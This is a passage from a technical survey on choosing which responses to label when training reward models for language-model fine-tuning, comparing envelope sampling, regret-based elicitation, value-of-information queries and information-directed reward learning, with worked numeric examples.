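| Base policy | 37.4% | 33.5% | More than 14,000 |
| Judge-optimised policy | 22.7% | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 20.3% | 2.1% | 450 |

Here the envelope formula has more effect, because each question has only two possible outputs and their probabilities are not tiny. But a developer with such a short list could label all 116 answers without drawing any of them twice. The clinical experiment is more informative for open-ended responses, which are impossible to list. It suggests that labelling the optimised policy's own responses gives most of the benefit when the judge has one main flaw.

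### What the envelope guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the true reward and the corrected judge to lie within the set of plausible rewards. Developers usually can't check this, as Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge. If the judge is wrong by more than S about some kind of response, the envelope may not cover a policy that scores highly under the true reward.

Envelope sampling also minimises only the coverage factor in the regret bound, not the error variance. That variance depends on how much the reward model learns from the labels, which the method doesn't predict. Spreading M labels over more kinds of response improves coverage but may leave larger errors on each kind.

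The theory also uses absolute scores, whereas a preference label records only which of two responses is better. Part of the theory would carry over, because the variance of the reward error equals half the mean squared error in the gap between two independently drawn responses. It would therefore make sense to draw both responses in a pair from the envelope. But the theory assumes that one expert score gives a response's true reward exactly, while a Bradley–Terry label is a noisy choice that gives little information about the size of a large gap. The label counts for rare bad outputs would have to be derived again.

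### Choosing queries by regret

Envelope sampling chooses queries by how probable a response might become. Another approach is to choose them by how much they would reduce the regret of the final choice. Regan and Boutilier (2009) proposed a rule of this kind in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. They study planning problems in which an agent moves through a series of states, and the planner knows only a range for each reward. Their program finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret, then queries the user on whether some reward is above or below a given value.

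Take three responses whose true rewards lie in these ranges:

| Response | Lowest possible reward | Highest possible reward | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Y | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Z | −3 | 0.8 | 5.5 |

X is the minimax-regret choice. Its regret is greatest when X is worth 1 and Y is worth 2.5. Z has the widest range, but it can't be better than X, so asking about it is useless. Asking whether Y is worth at least 1.25 is much more helpful. If the answer is no, X's maximum regret drops to 0.25. If the answer is yes, the best choice is Y, with a maximum regret of 0.75.

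For larger problems, Regan and Boutilier use a quicker rule. They multiply the width of each reward's range by how often the reward matters, either to the current policy or to the rival policy that would cause it the most regret. They then ask about the reward with the largest product. This extends the idea of labelling where the policy will go to include places it might mistakenly avoid.

In tests on small simulated planning problems, the approach found nearly optimal policies without learning the rewards precisely. The main obstacle to using it with language models is that it starts from a range for the reward of every possible response, and nobody has reliable ranges. There are also far too many possible responses to calculate maximum regret exactly. The rule also assumes that users answer questions about numerical values without error, and a preference label provides much less information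 than that.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) uses a related method for language models. It keeps every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the previous round's policy across these reward functions. This is more cautious than minimising maximum regret, because it compares each policy with a fixed reference instead of with the best policy for each reward function.

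However, Jia chooses queries by a separate rule. One response comes from the previous policy, and the other from a policy chosen to make the difference in their features as uncertain as possible. This rule ignores the estimated rewards, so it could select a response like Z. If the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the method is guaranteed to get within g of the best policy's reward using a number of labels that grows as κ²d²/g², ignoring logarithms, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). The language model version approximates both steps.

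### Choosing queries by the value of information

*Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) starts with a probability distribution over a user's preferences instead of a range. The user picks a favourite from a set of products, and the program then recommends a product. The best query has the highest expected value of information, but calculating this for every possible set takes a lot of computation.

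They found a shortcut for users who choose without error. The best set to ask about is also the best set to offer if the user could simply keep the favourite. For two options, this means finding the pair whose better member has the highest expected value. Consider the three options from the discussion of the knowledge gradient, with estimated values of 1, 0.5 and −2 and standard deviations of 0.2, 1 and 2. The expected value of the better member is:

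- options 1 and 2: 1.20
- options 1 and 3: 1.06
- options 2 and 3: 0.65

The best query compares options 1 and 2. Without it, the program would recommend option 1, which is worth 1 on average. An error-free answer would raise the expected value of the recommendation to 1.20. Applied to responses, this rule compares the current favourite with a strong but uncertain alternative. It therefore favours labels near the responses that an optimised policy would produce, though not only on them.

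With noisy choices, the two problems are no longer identical, but Viappiani and Boutilier bound the loss from treating them as the same. They tested the method on product recommendation, where one person's answers improve one recommendation. A preference label for a reward model affects responses to every prompt through the shared parameters. To find the label's value, a developer would have to predict how each possible answer changes the fitted model, and how that changes the optimised policy. Retraining to find this for thousands of candidate pairs would cost far more than the labels.

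*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner and colleagues, 2021) avoids valuing every answer in this way. The method draws several reward functions from a probability distribution that reflects the labels so far, and trains a policy on each. It finds the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then chooses the question expected to reveal most about that difference. Errors that affect both policies equally, or that neither policy would encounter, don't influence the choice.

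Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated control problems, including driving and robot movement, with answers generated from a known reward. The method performed as well as or better than earlier ones with significantly fewer queries. Applying it to a language model would require a separate training run for each sampled reward function. Reweighting a fixed set of base-policy responses would take less compute, since the exact form of the KL-regularised policy gives the weights. But n reweighted responses provide only about as much information as n/C responses would without reweighting, where C is the coverage coefficient, so this works only for moderate optimisation.

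The method also needs a probability distribution that reflects how wrong the reward model might be. Like an ensemble, the method misses any error that all the sampled reward functions share, such as overrating long answers. Asking people to compare the current policy's long answers with shorter ones could reveal this error even if the reward model's estimated uncertainty about length were zero.
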